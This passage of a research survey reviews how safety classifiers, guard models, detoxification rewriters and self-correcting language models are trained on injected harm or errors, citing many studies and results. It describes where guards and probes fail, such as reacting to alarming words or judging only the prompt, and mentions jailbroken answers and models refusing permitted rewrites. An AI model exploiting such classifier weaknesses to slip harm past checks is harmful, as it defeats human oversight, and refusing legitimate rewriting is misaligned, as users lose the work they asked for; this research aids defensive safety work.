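| Editor | Words changed, sexism | Words changed, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
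| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Human edits fell between the extremes on most of these measures, but a bigger problem was that many machine edits did not reverse the label. Two of the researchers read 100 edits by each model for each task. ChatGPT failed to reverse the label in 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate-speech edits. The overall figures imply that the other two models combined failed in about 79% and 84%, respectively. Flan-T5 changed about as many words in sexist texts as people did, but often the wrong ones. For example, it changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is still a sexist generalisation but entered the training data as harmless.

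ChatGPT's attempts to add hate are the closest match to injected harm in these studies, and they went wrong in two ways. Sometimes it refused, and some refusals got past a filter and into the training data, labelled "hate". At other times it wrote crude and repetitive insults. Sen and colleagues estimated how much each edited text helped a classifier predict its label. By this measure, the five easiest hateful texts all came from ChatGPT and contained the word "filthy". Sen and colleagues suspect that such easy examples are less useful for training than human edits of moderate difficulty.

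The comparison somewhat favoured the human edits, because people had checked them and discarded invalid ones, while the study deliberately left the machine edits unchecked to see what full automation would achieve. The result is therefore a better reason to check labels than to prefer human editors. Later work supports this reading. *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy* (2025) used the same size of Flan-T5 but guided its output towards both the desired label and the original meaning. This method had the best F1 on two of three test sets and in some cases beat prompting the more capable GPT-4o-mini. *Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* also reports that edits by language models can produce better hate-speech classifiers than human edits.

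### Probes trained without pairs

The probes that Wang and colleagues studied in 2025 show that transfer can fail badly when harmful and harmless examples come from different sources. These probes concern users' requests rather than models' answers, and the requests contained no inserted harm.

Wang and colleagues built probes for seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the activations at the last token of a request. The harmless training requests came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and the harmful ones came from one of two safety benchmarks, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on data similar to their training data.

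The probes detected 0% to 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench, two unfamiliar benchmarks that contain only harmful requests. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of the requests in Dolly, an unfamiliar set of harmless requests, so their errors on unfamiliar data were mostly harmful requests classified as safe. Larger models did not consistently improve the results. The probe that detected none of the HarmBench requests used the activations of a 27-billion-parameter model and had scored 99.4% on familiar data.

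When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to classify the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, the models correctly identified them as harmful at least 96.5% of the time. The probes had instead learned simpler cues. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, usually scoring above 95%. This agrees with the team's finding, described earlier, that the probes relied on sentence structure and alarming words.

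The threshold problem described earlier may explain some of the fall, because a probe that labels nearly all unfamiliar requests safe may still rank the harmful ones above the safe ones. But a developer who had seen only the 99% accuracy would not have known to change the threshold.

### Guard models in 2026

Developers often call safety classifiers for language models *guard models*, or guards. Current guards are larger than BERT and train on far more data, but they still make some of the same mistakes. *GLiGuard* (2026) introduces a guard for prompts and includes a manual review of the guard's errors. The guard raised many false alarms because it reacted to alarming words without considering the conversation, although some of the "errors" were arguably mistakes in the benchmark's labels. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), the verdicts of two of three guards agreed moderately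 with a list of banned sexual words (a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lists like this remove harmless writing by gay people and sex educators. The agreement doesn't prove that the guards rely on single words, since some of the text with those words may be unsuitable.

False alarms also have causes other than edited training data. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models and dedicated guards on the same items from seven benchmarks. One general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a post in which someone described themselves. The dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harm of types their documentation did not cover.

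As one remedy, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) trains a guard to judge whether the label "safe" or "unsafe" better explains every word of a text, so that it can't rely on a few telling words. The resulting guard was less likely to flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

Another remedy is to build better pairs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard for prompts whose training data pairs every narrow type of harmful request with a harmless type that has the same topic and vocabulary. Requests about committing arson and about investigating it both mention accelerants, so the guard can't rely on that word to tell them apart. The harmless requests are written as plausible questions rather than as minimal edits of harmful ones. On seven benchmarks, the smaller of two versions had an average F1 of 0.909 and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts. These good results reflect the whole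 design and don't isolate the effect of the pairs.

Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, come closest to repeating the earlier experiments with answers written by language models. They first trained their guard on 478,532 fully synthetic answers. Nearly 98% of the harmful ones were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. To test for this, they had models write 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through while the other stays safe. The guard was right about both answers in only 13.9% of the pairs. In the rest, it gave both answers the same verdict, flagging both in 45.8% of the pairs and neither in 40.4%, so it had evidently learned to judge the prompt.

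They then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 more answers, again in pairs with the same prompt and similar wording. For about half of the harmful answers, a model wrote a safe opening and a harmful continuation separately, and the two were then joined. This is close to injection, except that the harm continues the answer instead of interrupting it. The final guard averages the weights of the copy and the original.

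The guard was tested on six public benchmarks of complete answers, with no harm inserted by the experimenters. Average F1 rose from 0.728 to 0.836. The false positive rate fell from 23.0% to 14.3%, and the share of harmful answers missed fell from 30.2% to 19.5%. Paired data can therefore reduce both kinds of error, at least as part of a larger training recipe. But on WildGuardTest, a benchmark that includes attempts to trick models, the guard missed 30% of the harmful answers, slightly more than before.

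In an early failed attempt by Lenin and colleagues, different models wrote the safe and harmful answers. Accuracy on the 332 test pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but average F1 on the public benchmarks rose by less than 0.002. They think the guard had partly learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. The insertion trace in the worked example had much the same effect. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) likewise traces a wording shortcut in answer guards to the composition of their training data, and finds the shortcut weaker in guards trained on more varied safe answers.

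In another attempt, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching harmful ones. False alarms halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. The one-sided sexism edits had the opposite effect because they led the classifier to associate gender words with harm. In both cases, the training data contained too few examples of the same subject under the other label.

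Even well-matched pairs did not help on their own. In an earlier round, the copy trained on pairs scored 0.691 on the public benchmarks, below the original guard's 0.728. Retraining from the start on the original data mixed with the pairs gave 0.707. Only averaging the copy's weights with the original guard's improved the score, probably because it preserved abilities that training on the pairs alone had weakened.

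The benchmarks were also not fully independent of the training data, because Lenin and colleagues decided what kinds of pairs to write by looking at the guard's errors on the same six benchmarks. They screened out near-copies of the test answers, but the pairs still targeted weaknesses found with these tests, so the gain on new answers could be smaller. The guard's policy also does not cover everything that the hate-speech studies did. It counts a rude answer as safe if the answer gives no practical help with causing harm, so the guard's success is only weak evidence that a classifier trained on planted sexist remarks would recognise sexism in a chatbot's own advice.

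## Rewriters trained on artificially toxic sentences

The closest test of training rewriters on injected harm comes from *text detoxification*, the task of making a rude or hateful sentence neutral while keeping its meaning. Pletenev and colleagues trained rewriters to turn the artificially toxic sentences described earlier back into the originals, then tested them on toxic sentences written by people. Rewriters trained on originals that resembled the test sentences did slightly worse than one trained on human-written toxic sentences, and those trained on originals from film reviews did much worse.

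### Detoxification and its measures

Most detoxification models are *sequence-to-sequence* models, which read one text and generate another. They learn from *parallel pairs*, each consisting of a toxic sentence *x* and a neutral version *y*. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the neutral version, given the toxic sentence and the tokens so far. More exactly, it minimises

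loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is token number t of the neutral version and the sum runs over all its tokens. Nothing in this formula refers to toxicity. The model learns to reproduce whatever differences exist between the two sides of its pairs, including accidental ones.

The usual English pairs of toxic and neutral sentences come from *ParaDetox*, by Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022). They paid crowdworkers to rewrite 21,000 toxic sentences from Reddit, Twitter and a collection of online comments. Other workers checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and was no longer offensive, and 12,610 sentences had at least one accepted rewrite. For example, in "so why would anyone believe this moron?", "this moron" became "this person". The workers made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average, so this is close to word-level injection in reverse, with natural toxic sentences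 edited to make them neutral.

Researchers usually score a rewriter with three automatic measures:

- *Style accuracy* is the share of outputs that a toxicity classifier considers non-toxic.
- *Similarity* is a model's estimate of how much of the original meaning the output keeps.
- *Fluency* is the share of outputs that another classifier considers grammatical.

The *joint score*, J, multiplies the three for each output and then averages over all *n* outputs:

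J = (1/n) × Σ style accuracy × similarity × fluency

For a single output, style accuracy and fluency are normally 0 or 1. Suppose a rewriter produces three grammatical sentences. The first is harmless and has a similarity of 0.8, the second repeats the insult, and the third is harmless but has a similarity of only 0.1 because it changes the subject. Multiplying the three scores for each sentence gives 0.8, 0 and 0.1, which average to a J of 0.3. Because the scores are multiplied, a rewriter can't score well by copying its input or by replacing everything with an unrelated polite remark.

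Human rewrites got a J of only 0.66 in the original evaluation by Logacheva and colleagues, partly because removing an insult lowers the similarity score, so J should not be read as a success rate. J also depends on how a study estimates similarity. *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2023) replaced the original estimate with BLEURT, which agrees better with human ratings. Rewriters trained on human pairs scored about 0.86 on the old estimate but only about 0.63 on BLEURT, so J values from different studies are often not comparable.

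The ranking also doesn't always match human opinion. Logacheva and colleagues had researchers rate some outputs by hand. Deleting swear words had an automatic J of 0.46, but the raters found only 21% of its outputs acceptable on all three criteria. A rewriter trained on the human pairs had an automatic J of 0.68, and the raters found 76% of its outputs acceptable. Across the systems they rated, automatic and manual J hardly correlated. That comparison used the older similarity estimate, but small differences in J still deserve caution.

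### Making neutral sentences toxic

Pletenev and colleagues had five language models each write toxic versions of two sets of sentences, the neutral side of ParaDetox and the negative film reviews. For each of the ten sets of pairs, they trained a copy of BART, a small sequence-to-sequence model, to turn the toxic version back into the original. They trained another copy on ParaDetox's human-written pairs. The test used ParaDetox's own toxic sentences, so the ten copies trained on artificial harm were tested on natural harm.

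| Source of the toxic side | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | J | Distinct insults in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.889 | 0.634 | 0.865 | 0.481 | 390 |
| **ParaDetox sentences** | | | | | |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.827 | 0.620 | 0.854 | 0.434 | 342 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.850 | 0.634 | 0.844 | 0.451 | 293 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.794 | 0.645 | 0.847 | 0.428 | 320 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.863 | 0.623 | 0.854 | 0.455 | 367 |
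| Cogito v1 8B | 0.868 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.459 | 310 |
| **Film reviews** | | | | | |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.864 | 0.481 | 0.764 | 0.322 | 353 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.826 | 0.559 | 0.794 | 0.362 | 326 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.812 | 0.544 | 0.800 | 0.349 | 363 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.868 | 0.490 | 0.787 | 0.338 | 386 |
| Cogito v1 8B | 0.875 | 0.472 | 0.801 | 0.334 | 371 |

All ten rewriters trained on artificial toxicity did worse than the one trained on human toxicity. Those trained on ParaDetox sentences still reached 89% to 95% of its score, so most of what they learned transferred to real toxicity. Those trained on film reviews reached 67% to 75%.

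The better result comes from an unusually favourable set-up. Every neutral sentence in ParaDetox is a rewrite of a real toxic post, so the language models only had to put back rudeness that had been removed. The training sentences also had the same topics and style as the test sentences. A developer who injects harm into ordinary benign text lacks these advantages. The film reviews are closer to that situation, although some of the drop may be due to the difference between film reviews and social-media posts.

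The paper's "Human Evaluation" section used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and no person rated the outputs. Excluding ties, GPT-4.1 preferred the output of the rewriter trained on human data in 51% to 62% of comparisons. The lower figure is barely above an even split.

### Vocabulary or distorted meaning

Pletenev and colleagues attribute the gap to the language models using too few different insults. The human data contained the most distinct insults, and the rewriter trained on it left 34 in its outputs, compared with 36 to 49 for the others. A rewriter would probably struggle with insults that were not in its training data.

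However, the table gives this explanation little support. Among the five sets made from ParaDetox sentences, the correlation between the number of distinct insults and J is about −0.05. Across all ten artificial sets it is −0.62, so sets with more insults tended to have a lower J. Qwen3 32B used 386 different insults in its film reviews, nearly as many as people did, yet J was only 0.338.

Pletenev and colleagues also point to repetition, which a count of distinct insults does not measure. In their example, Qwen3 32B used one swear word more than 15,000 times, while the most common one in the human data occurred about 6,000 times. But Qwen3 32B also produced the second-best artificial set from ParaDetox sentences. Llama 3 8B used its most common swear word only about 8,000 times, yet the rewriters trained on its data did worse than those trained on Qwen3 32B's with both sources of sentences.

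The separate measures are more informative. A rewriter that fails to recognise unfamiliar insults should leave them in, which would lower its style accuracy. With the ParaDetox sentences, average style accuracy fell from 0.889 to 0.840 while similarity and fluency barely changed, which roughly fits this pattern. A narrow vocabulary could therefore explain part of this small gap, but not the differences between the language models.

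Rewriters trained on film reviews removed toxicity about as well as those trained on ParaDetox sentences, with a slightly higher average style accuracy of 0.849. However, similarity fell sharply, from 0.634 to an average of 0.509, and fluency fell from 0.865 to 0.789. J was highest for the two film-review sets with the highest similarity. Pletenev and colleagues attribute most of the larger drop in J to distorted meaning, but they call the lack of diversity the root cause of the overall result.

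Distorted pairs could teach a rewriter to change a sentence's meaning. Suppose a review calls a plot slow, and a language model's "toxic version" calls the director an idiot. To reproduce the original, the rewriter has to turn an insult to a person into a comment about a plot. After thousands of such examples, it would learn to change what a sentence is about as part of detoxifying it. Given a real insult, it would then remove some of the meaning along with the insult.

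More varied insults would not solve this problem, because the two texts in each pair need to differ only in the harm. Inserting a whole harmful sentence meets this condition, although it may teach the rewriter only to delete. If a language model paraphrases the host text instead, the developer should check each pair for changes in meaning. A better test of the vocabulary explanation would replace the repeated insults with varied ones and change nothing else in the pairs.

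### Real toxic sentences with artificial clean versions

The results are better when the toxic side is real and a language model writes the clean side. In *LLMs to Replace Crowdsourcing For Parallel Data Creation?*, Moskovskiy, Pletenev and Panchenko (2024) kept the toxic sentences from ParaDetox and had versions of Llama 3 write the neutral ones. They trained BART on these pairs and tested it on ParaDetox's natural toxicity. BART's J was 0.444 when it was trained on human rewrites, and between 0.411 and 0.462 when it was trained on artificial rewrites from models that had seen ten examples of good rewriting.

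Three people also rated the outputs in this study. By their ratings, J was 0.661 for the rewriter trained on human pairs, and 0.733 and 0.762 for those trained on rewrites by two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Rewriters trained on the smaller Llama's rewrites scored slightly lower than the one trained on human pairs, at 0.629 and 0.635.

Without the ten examples, the language models rewrote too freely, and BART learned to do the same. BART's style accuracy rose above 0.92, but its similarity fell from 0.616 to about 0.5 or less. This resembles the film-review result, although here the distortion was in the clean sentences.

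Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025), in *SynthDetoxM*, extended the method to German, Spanish, French and Russian. They collected posts that people had labelled toxic, used several language models to rewrite them, and kept the best rewrites. For every language except French, they compared the resulting pairs with a human-written collection by training a larger model, mT0-XL, on 400 pairs per language from each. The tests again used toxic sentences paired with human rewrites. The paper gives two sets of results that do not quite agree, but in both, training on the artificial rewrites gave higher J scores, by 0.003 to 0.081. With all 4,000 artificial pairs per language, the lead was 0.036 to 0.136.

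This comparison somewhat favors the artificial data, because the researchers chose the rewrites partly by style accuracy and similarity, which are also components of J. Still, the findings agree with those for English. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which had a language model rewrite real hate speech, also concludes that language models rewrite it about as well as human annotators.

It matters which side of the training data is artificial. The toxic side is the rewriter's input, so making it artificial creates a distribution shift between the training inputs and the real ones. If the clean side is artificial instead, the inputs are still realistic, but the rewriter learns to produce the language model's answers and may copy its mistakes and habits. A developer can catch such mistakes fairly easily by checking rewrites for remaining toxicity and lost meaning, but it is harder to check whether an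 invented insult resembles the ones that people use.

Machine translation offers a comparison. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, trained French-to-English systems on human translations, with and without extra pairs in which a machine had written one side. When the test sentences were originally French, the systems with machine-written French inputs always scored below the system with no extra pairs, and those with machine-written English outputs scored best on most test sets. Machine-written inputs helped only when the French test sentences were themselves translations from English, and in that case they gave the best scores.

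These scores measure word overlap with a reference translation. On originally French sentences, however, human judges found no significant difference in accuracy between the systems, and they rated the English of the system trained with artificial inputs as the most fluent. Bogoychev and Sennrich also found that training on artificial outputs was more sensitive to the quality of the system that wrote them. The comparison supports the worry about unrealistic inputs, but it also shows that artificial outputs have a drawback. It probably understates how much unrealistic inputs matter for injected harm, because the translation systems also trained on 35.8 million human-translated pairs, while the rewriters that Pletenev and colleagues trained on artificial toxicity had no real toxic sentences.

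The better arrangement requires natural harm, which is scarce for chatbot answers, but it may not need many examples. Logacheva and colleagues got a J of 0.62 from 1,000 human pairs, compared with 0.68 from the full set. Mishra and colleagues collected more than 1,000 harmful answers, and a language model could write a clean version of each. It is unknown whether that would be enough for long answers.

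### Adding real harm without rewrites

A rewriter can also learn from real toxic sentences that nobody has rewritten. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, did this in two stages with language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The first stage was ordinary training on 20% of the ParaDetox pairs, minus those in which the two sides differed too much in meaning. The second was reinforcement learning on the toxic sentences alone. The model wrote four versions of each sentence, and each version received a reward:

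reward = λ × probability that the version is non-toxic + similarity to the original

The weight λ sets how much removing toxicity counts relative to keeping the meaning. Training then made the versions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model.

Yu and colleagues tested the models on ParaDetox and on two unfamiliar collections. One came from the data of an earlier system called DetoxLLM and contains usernames, web addresses and emojis, so its harm appears to be natural. The other came from the website Hugging Face, and Yu and colleagues do not explain how its toxic sentences arose. The table compares J for the two-stage method with J for ordinary training on all the human pairs. These scores cannot be compared with those of Pletenev and colleagues because Yu and colleagues used the older similarity estimate.

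| Model and training | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM data | Hugging Face data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all human pairs | 0.654 | 0.445 | 0.687 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two stages | 0.696 | 0.513 | 0.727 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all human pairs | 0.669 | 0.406 | 0.656 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two stages | 0.683 | 0.519 | 0.714 |

The two-stage method did better in every comparison, and most of its largest gains were on unfamiliar data. But the toxicity classifier still flagged more than a quarter of its outputs on the DetoxLLM data.

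Some of the improvement may come from training on a reward that resembled the final evaluation. The two used different models, but both measured toxicity and similarity. On ParaDetox, the two-stage Llama had a higher J score than the human rewrites, which scored 0.654. This more likely reflects the limits of J than better rewriting, and Yu and colleagues did not have people rate the outputs.

The first stage was still necessary. With reinforcement learning alone, J on ParaDetox was only 0.527, and the model refused to rewrite 99 of the 671 test sentences. Removing the filter for distorted pairs lowered J from 0.696 to 0.676, which fits the idea that distorted pairs hurt performance. But the similarity score hardly changed, so the filter did not help in the expected way. These human pairs probably contained less distortion than the toxic film reviews.

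A developer could try the same method with injected harm, training the rewriter on injected pairs in the first stage and on unedited harmful answers in the second. The second stage would train it on real inputs without anyone having to write a good version of each. Yu and colleagues used human pairs, so this extension is untested. It would also need a classifier that detects natural harm, because the rewriter gets no useful reward for removing harm that the classifier misses.

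### Guiding a rewriter with marked spans

A developer who records where each harmful span was injected could use that record to teach a rewriter to change only the harmful part. *AEGIS* tested this kind of guidance, but all the harm was natural, and people marked the spans in the training data. The researchers trained an English detector on HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, and trained others for Chinese and Korean. Small language models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 families then rewrote posts using the detected spans.

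In one comparison, guidance raised an automatic similarity score from 0.82 to 0.90 and lowered an automatic toxicity score from 0.84 to 0.35. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, also rated guided rewriting higher for preserving meaning, but slightly lower for removing toxicity (4.00 out of 5, compared with 4.37 without guidance). The automatic toxicity score may favour guided rewriting because it partly relies on the same detector that supplied the spans. When the rewriter also revised its work in response to feedback, Gemini's rating for removing toxicity rose to 4.66.

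The results also varied with the language model and the language, and the *AEGIS* paper concludes only that guidance helps under some conditions. Its detectors' best F1 scores on tokens inside harmful spans were 0.78 for English, 0.72 for Chinese and 0.69 for Korean. A detector trained on injected spans might do worse on natural harm, and the rewriter would then receive wrong guidance.

Two examples in the paper show when marking a span is useful. A Korean comment ends with an insult to left-wingers, and deleting the insult leaves the rest of the comment intact, much like removing an injected sentence. In a Chinese example, "Disabled people are a burden to society" is rewritten to say that disabled people are part of society. The harm in that sentence is the claim itself, so the rewriter had to replace the meaning it was supposed to preserve.

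### From short posts to long answers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns short, openly offensive posts. ParaDetox contains only sentences of 5 to 20 tokens. *SynthDetoxM* splits long posts into separate examples, drops sentences without a detected toxic part, and limits the Russian texts to 30 words. It lists its focus on explicit toxicity as a limitation. A rewriter of chatbot answers would have to find the harm among perhaps twenty sentences and leave the harmless ones unchanged, which these tests hardly measure.

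ParaDetox also leaves out much of the harm that can't be removed by cutting a word or phrase. Workers could decline to rewrite a sentence if removing the offence would change its meaning, and Logacheva and colleagues preferred to exclude such cases. One of their examples is "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" The selection makes sense for a dataset of paraphrases, but it means that even a perfect score on ParaDetox would not show that a rewriter can repair the slanted leadership answer. Yu and colleagues report that their models handle implicit toxicity poorly because the training data contains too little of it.

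*PolicyMem* (2026) is a recent exception that uses answers from language models instead of posts. It describes a system that rewrites answers flagged as unsafe and checks them again. An automatic assessor accepted 99.1% of them after one rewrite, and the results were similar on three collections not used to train the rewriter. This is encouraging for transfer between collections, but an assessor that checks only for safety would also accept a rewrite that had lost the useful advice. The success rate was 77% when rewrites also had to preserve information and be helpful.

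## Language models trained to retract errors and harm placed in their output

A language model trained to repair its own answers does not need a separate rewriter. Developers usually train such models on answers with inserted faults, because a program can produce those in any quantity. The trained models retract most of the faults that testers insert but often miss their own. The cleanest evidence comes from arithmetic and Sudoku. A 2026 experiment on harmful text found a similar gap on ordinary harmful requests, and nearly closed it by also training the models on their own output.

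### How BSAFE teaches a model to backtrack

BSAFE, the self-correction method that Sel and colleagues published in 2025, trains on the data described earlier. To make it, Gemma 2 27B wrote answers that turn harmful and a safe replacement for each harmful passage. The harm could be slight. In an example the researchers gave Gemma to imitate, an answer about how a good leader operates praises clear vision and open communication, then adds "He is smart and confident." The replacement is "They are smart and confident."

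Each training example contains the question, the good opening, the harmful sentence, a "backtrack" marker, an exact copy of the harmful sentence, a "replace" marker, and finally the replacement. The model also trains on general instructions and maths problems, so that it does not learn to mark a fault in every answer.

Each marker names the policy that the text broke, so a developer can make one kind of retraction rarer without affecting the others. This could help a medical researcher who needs answers that a health policy would normally block.

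Call the harmful sentence *h* and the replacement *r*. In simplified form, training maximises

log p(backtrack, h, replace, r | question, opening, h)

The model learns to write the text before the bar, given the text after it. The harmful sentence *h* appears on both sides. After the bar it is only context, so training never raises the probability of writing *h* straight after a good opening. The model is trained to write *h* only after the backtrack marker, where repeating the sentence identifies the words to withdraw. If training had also rewarded writing *h* the first time, the 128,000 examples would have taught the model to turn harmful halfway through an answer and then correct itself.

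This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the model only ever practises on harm that it did not choose to write.

### What the BSAFE tests measured

Sel and colleagues first tested BSAFE on the set mentioned earlier, 100 answers that break off just after turning toxic. Gemini 2.0 classified each continuation as harmful or not. For Gemma 2 9B, 52% of the continuations were harmful after ordinary instruction tuning and 9% after BSAFE training. Across four models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, the rate fell from 52–69% to 6–9%.

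A version of Gemma 2 9B trained to abandon a harmful answer and start again scored 45%, little better than the ordinary model. With 100 questions, that difference could be due to chance. The model was trained with the method from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, whose training examples turn harmful at the first word, whereas this test placed the harm later in the answer. The result may therefore be weak because the training did not transfer to harm at a later position.

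The second benchmark, Harmful HEx-PHI, pairs harmful requests with harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 wrote. BSAFE models continued these answers harmfully in 5% to 6.3% of cases, compared with 61% to 77% for the instruction-tuned models.

In both benchmarks, the testers supplied the harmful text. A BSAFE model rarely continues such text, which is useful against attackers who can insert it, but the results don't show whether the model would catch harmful text that it started itself. They also don't show how often it used the backtrack marker, since a model can pass by changing the subject instead.

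### Resetting and recovery training

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, did test retraction on models' own answers. Their models learned to emit a reset marker, after which the software discards the answer so far and the model writes a new one. The harmful openings in the training data came from a public collection of better and worse chatbot answers. Nobody had inserted the harm into these answers, but the models being trained had not written them. In the test, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B wrote their own answers to 1,033 harmful prompts.

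After supervised training, in which the models imitated examples of resetting, Gemma reset in only 2.4% of answers and Llama in 0.2%. The researchers then used preference tuning, which makes the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely. In some pairs, the better answer reset after a harmful opening, and in others, the worse answer reset after a safe one. The reset rates rose to 60.6% for Gemma and 49.9% for Llama. Gemma's answers were unsafe 6.1% of the time and Llama's 1.5%, compared with 10.8% and 5.2% after the same tuning without resets.

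The reset rates do not measure recall, because most of the answers would have been safe anyway, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets interrupted harmless text. Still, safety did improve, and the preference pairs were as off-policy as the supervised examples. Training on another model's harmful output can evidently teach a model to retract some of its own, if the training makes it use the marker often enough.

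Researchers have adapted the idea to *diffusion language models*, which start from a fully masked answer and fill in words at any position over many steps. Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, found that inserting a single token from a harmful answer at the first of 128 steps raised one model's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 21%. Their training method inserts harmful text into half-finished answers and rewards the model for finishing them safely. This improved resistance to such insertions and to ordinary jailbreak attempts, but the harmful text used in training still came from answers that the researchers supplied.

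### Injected errors in arithmetic and Sudoku

Harm is hard to score, so it is difficult to tell whether retraction fails because of the training data. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, avoided this problem by using tasks with exact answers. They took the idea of injecting mistakes from self-driving cars, where engineers shift the camera view at random during training so that the car learns to steer back to the middle of its lane. They tested whether training a language model on injected mistakes would similarly teach it to correct itself.

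The researchers used three small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, with every step written out. For each task, they trained two copies of each model, one on only correct solutions and the other on a set in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four injected errors.

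A program injected each error by replacing a correct step with a wrong one, then adding "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. As in BSAFE, training rewarded the model only for the admission and the correction, not for producing the wrong step.

Wu and colleagues designed the injected errors to resemble real ones. They read through mistakes that trained models made in multiplication, then wrote an injector that imitated them. Half of its errors in addition steps were wrongly carried or forgotten digits, and the rest changed one or two digits or shifted the result by a small amount. To test the injector, they collected 100 solutions in which a model had gone wrong, stopped each one just before its first mistake, and had the injector generate 10,000 wrong steps at that point. The model's exact mistake appeared at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.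 For Qwen, many of these matches were not rare flukes, since the injector gave the exact mistake a probability above 15% in 70% of cases.

Few developers of safety models could imitate natural harm this closely, yet the training transferred poorly. In the test, each model had to continue a solution that stopped immediately after an error. Some errors came from the injector, and others were natural mistakes by the copy trained only on correct solutions.

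| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Qwen's multiplication was the mildest case, since it still recognised most natural errors. But it corrected only 40% of natural errors, compared with 99% of injected ones. In a quarter of its failures to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step.

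The training improved final accuracy only a little. In multiplication, the models gained less than five percentage points. In Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about ten points and Gemma gained nothing. Giving more weight to the admission and correction steps in Qwen's multiplication training made little difference. More random sampling also made little difference, apart from modest gains for Gemma and Llama.

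The "natural" errors came from a close relative of the tested model, trained from the same starting point on correct solutions, so they were not strictly the tested model's own. A model might do even worse on mistakes it had just made itself. Wu and colleagues measured the injector's coverage only for multiplication, so the steepest fall, in Sudoku, could partly reflect errors that the injector imitated badly. Gemma's multiplication result is better evidence, because recognition fell by 63 percentage points even though the injector could reproduce 99% of the mistakes.

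### Why covering the errors was not enough

The injector produced the right kinds of error but mostly in the wrong places, because it chose steps at random, while a model goes wrong at the steps that are difficult for it. At those steps, the model assigns the wrong result the highest probability. An injected error usually replaces a result that the model would have got right, so the model assigns the error a low probability.

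A model could catch nearly all injected errors but none of its own. Suppose it gets 95% of steps right and flags a step whenever the result differs from the one it would have written. At least 95% of randomly injected errors fall on steps that the model can do, so it flags those errors and can correct them. But it flags none of its own errors, because each one is exactly what it would have written. Imitating the types of error more closely would not change either result.

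This resembles the insertion trace discussed earlier, except that the clue to the error is a mismatch between the text and the model's own predictions, not anything in the text itself. A human reader who checked the injected examples for realism would therefore not notice it.

The models did not follow this rule exactly. Qwen corrected only about half of the natural multiplication errors that it flagged. It would have corrected nearly all of them if it had flagged them only because it would have written the correct result. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn separate procedures for checking a step and computing it, without learning to use the check to change the computation. They also considered whether checking was too hard, since checking a sum takes about as much work as doing it. To test this, they included Sudoku, where it is easy to see that a move breaks the rules, but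 recognition collapsed there too.

Separate evidence suggests that language models detect when text differs from what they would have written. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was less uncertain about the next word when reading its own answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, they also found an internal signal that tracks how unexpected the latest token was. Artificially strengthening this signal made the model less certain about what came next, so the signal affects the model's predictions.

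That supports the general idea but not its application to the arithmetic experiment. The difference between a model's own text and other text was nearly absent in models of about 2 billion parameters, which are larger than those Wu and colleagues used. When Llama 3.1 70B had to detect whether someone else had written the start of its answer, it compared the answer with a plan it had formed while reading the prompt, rather than relying on the surprise signal. If retraction works similarly, a model would detect harm that departs from its plan but miss harm that was part of it.

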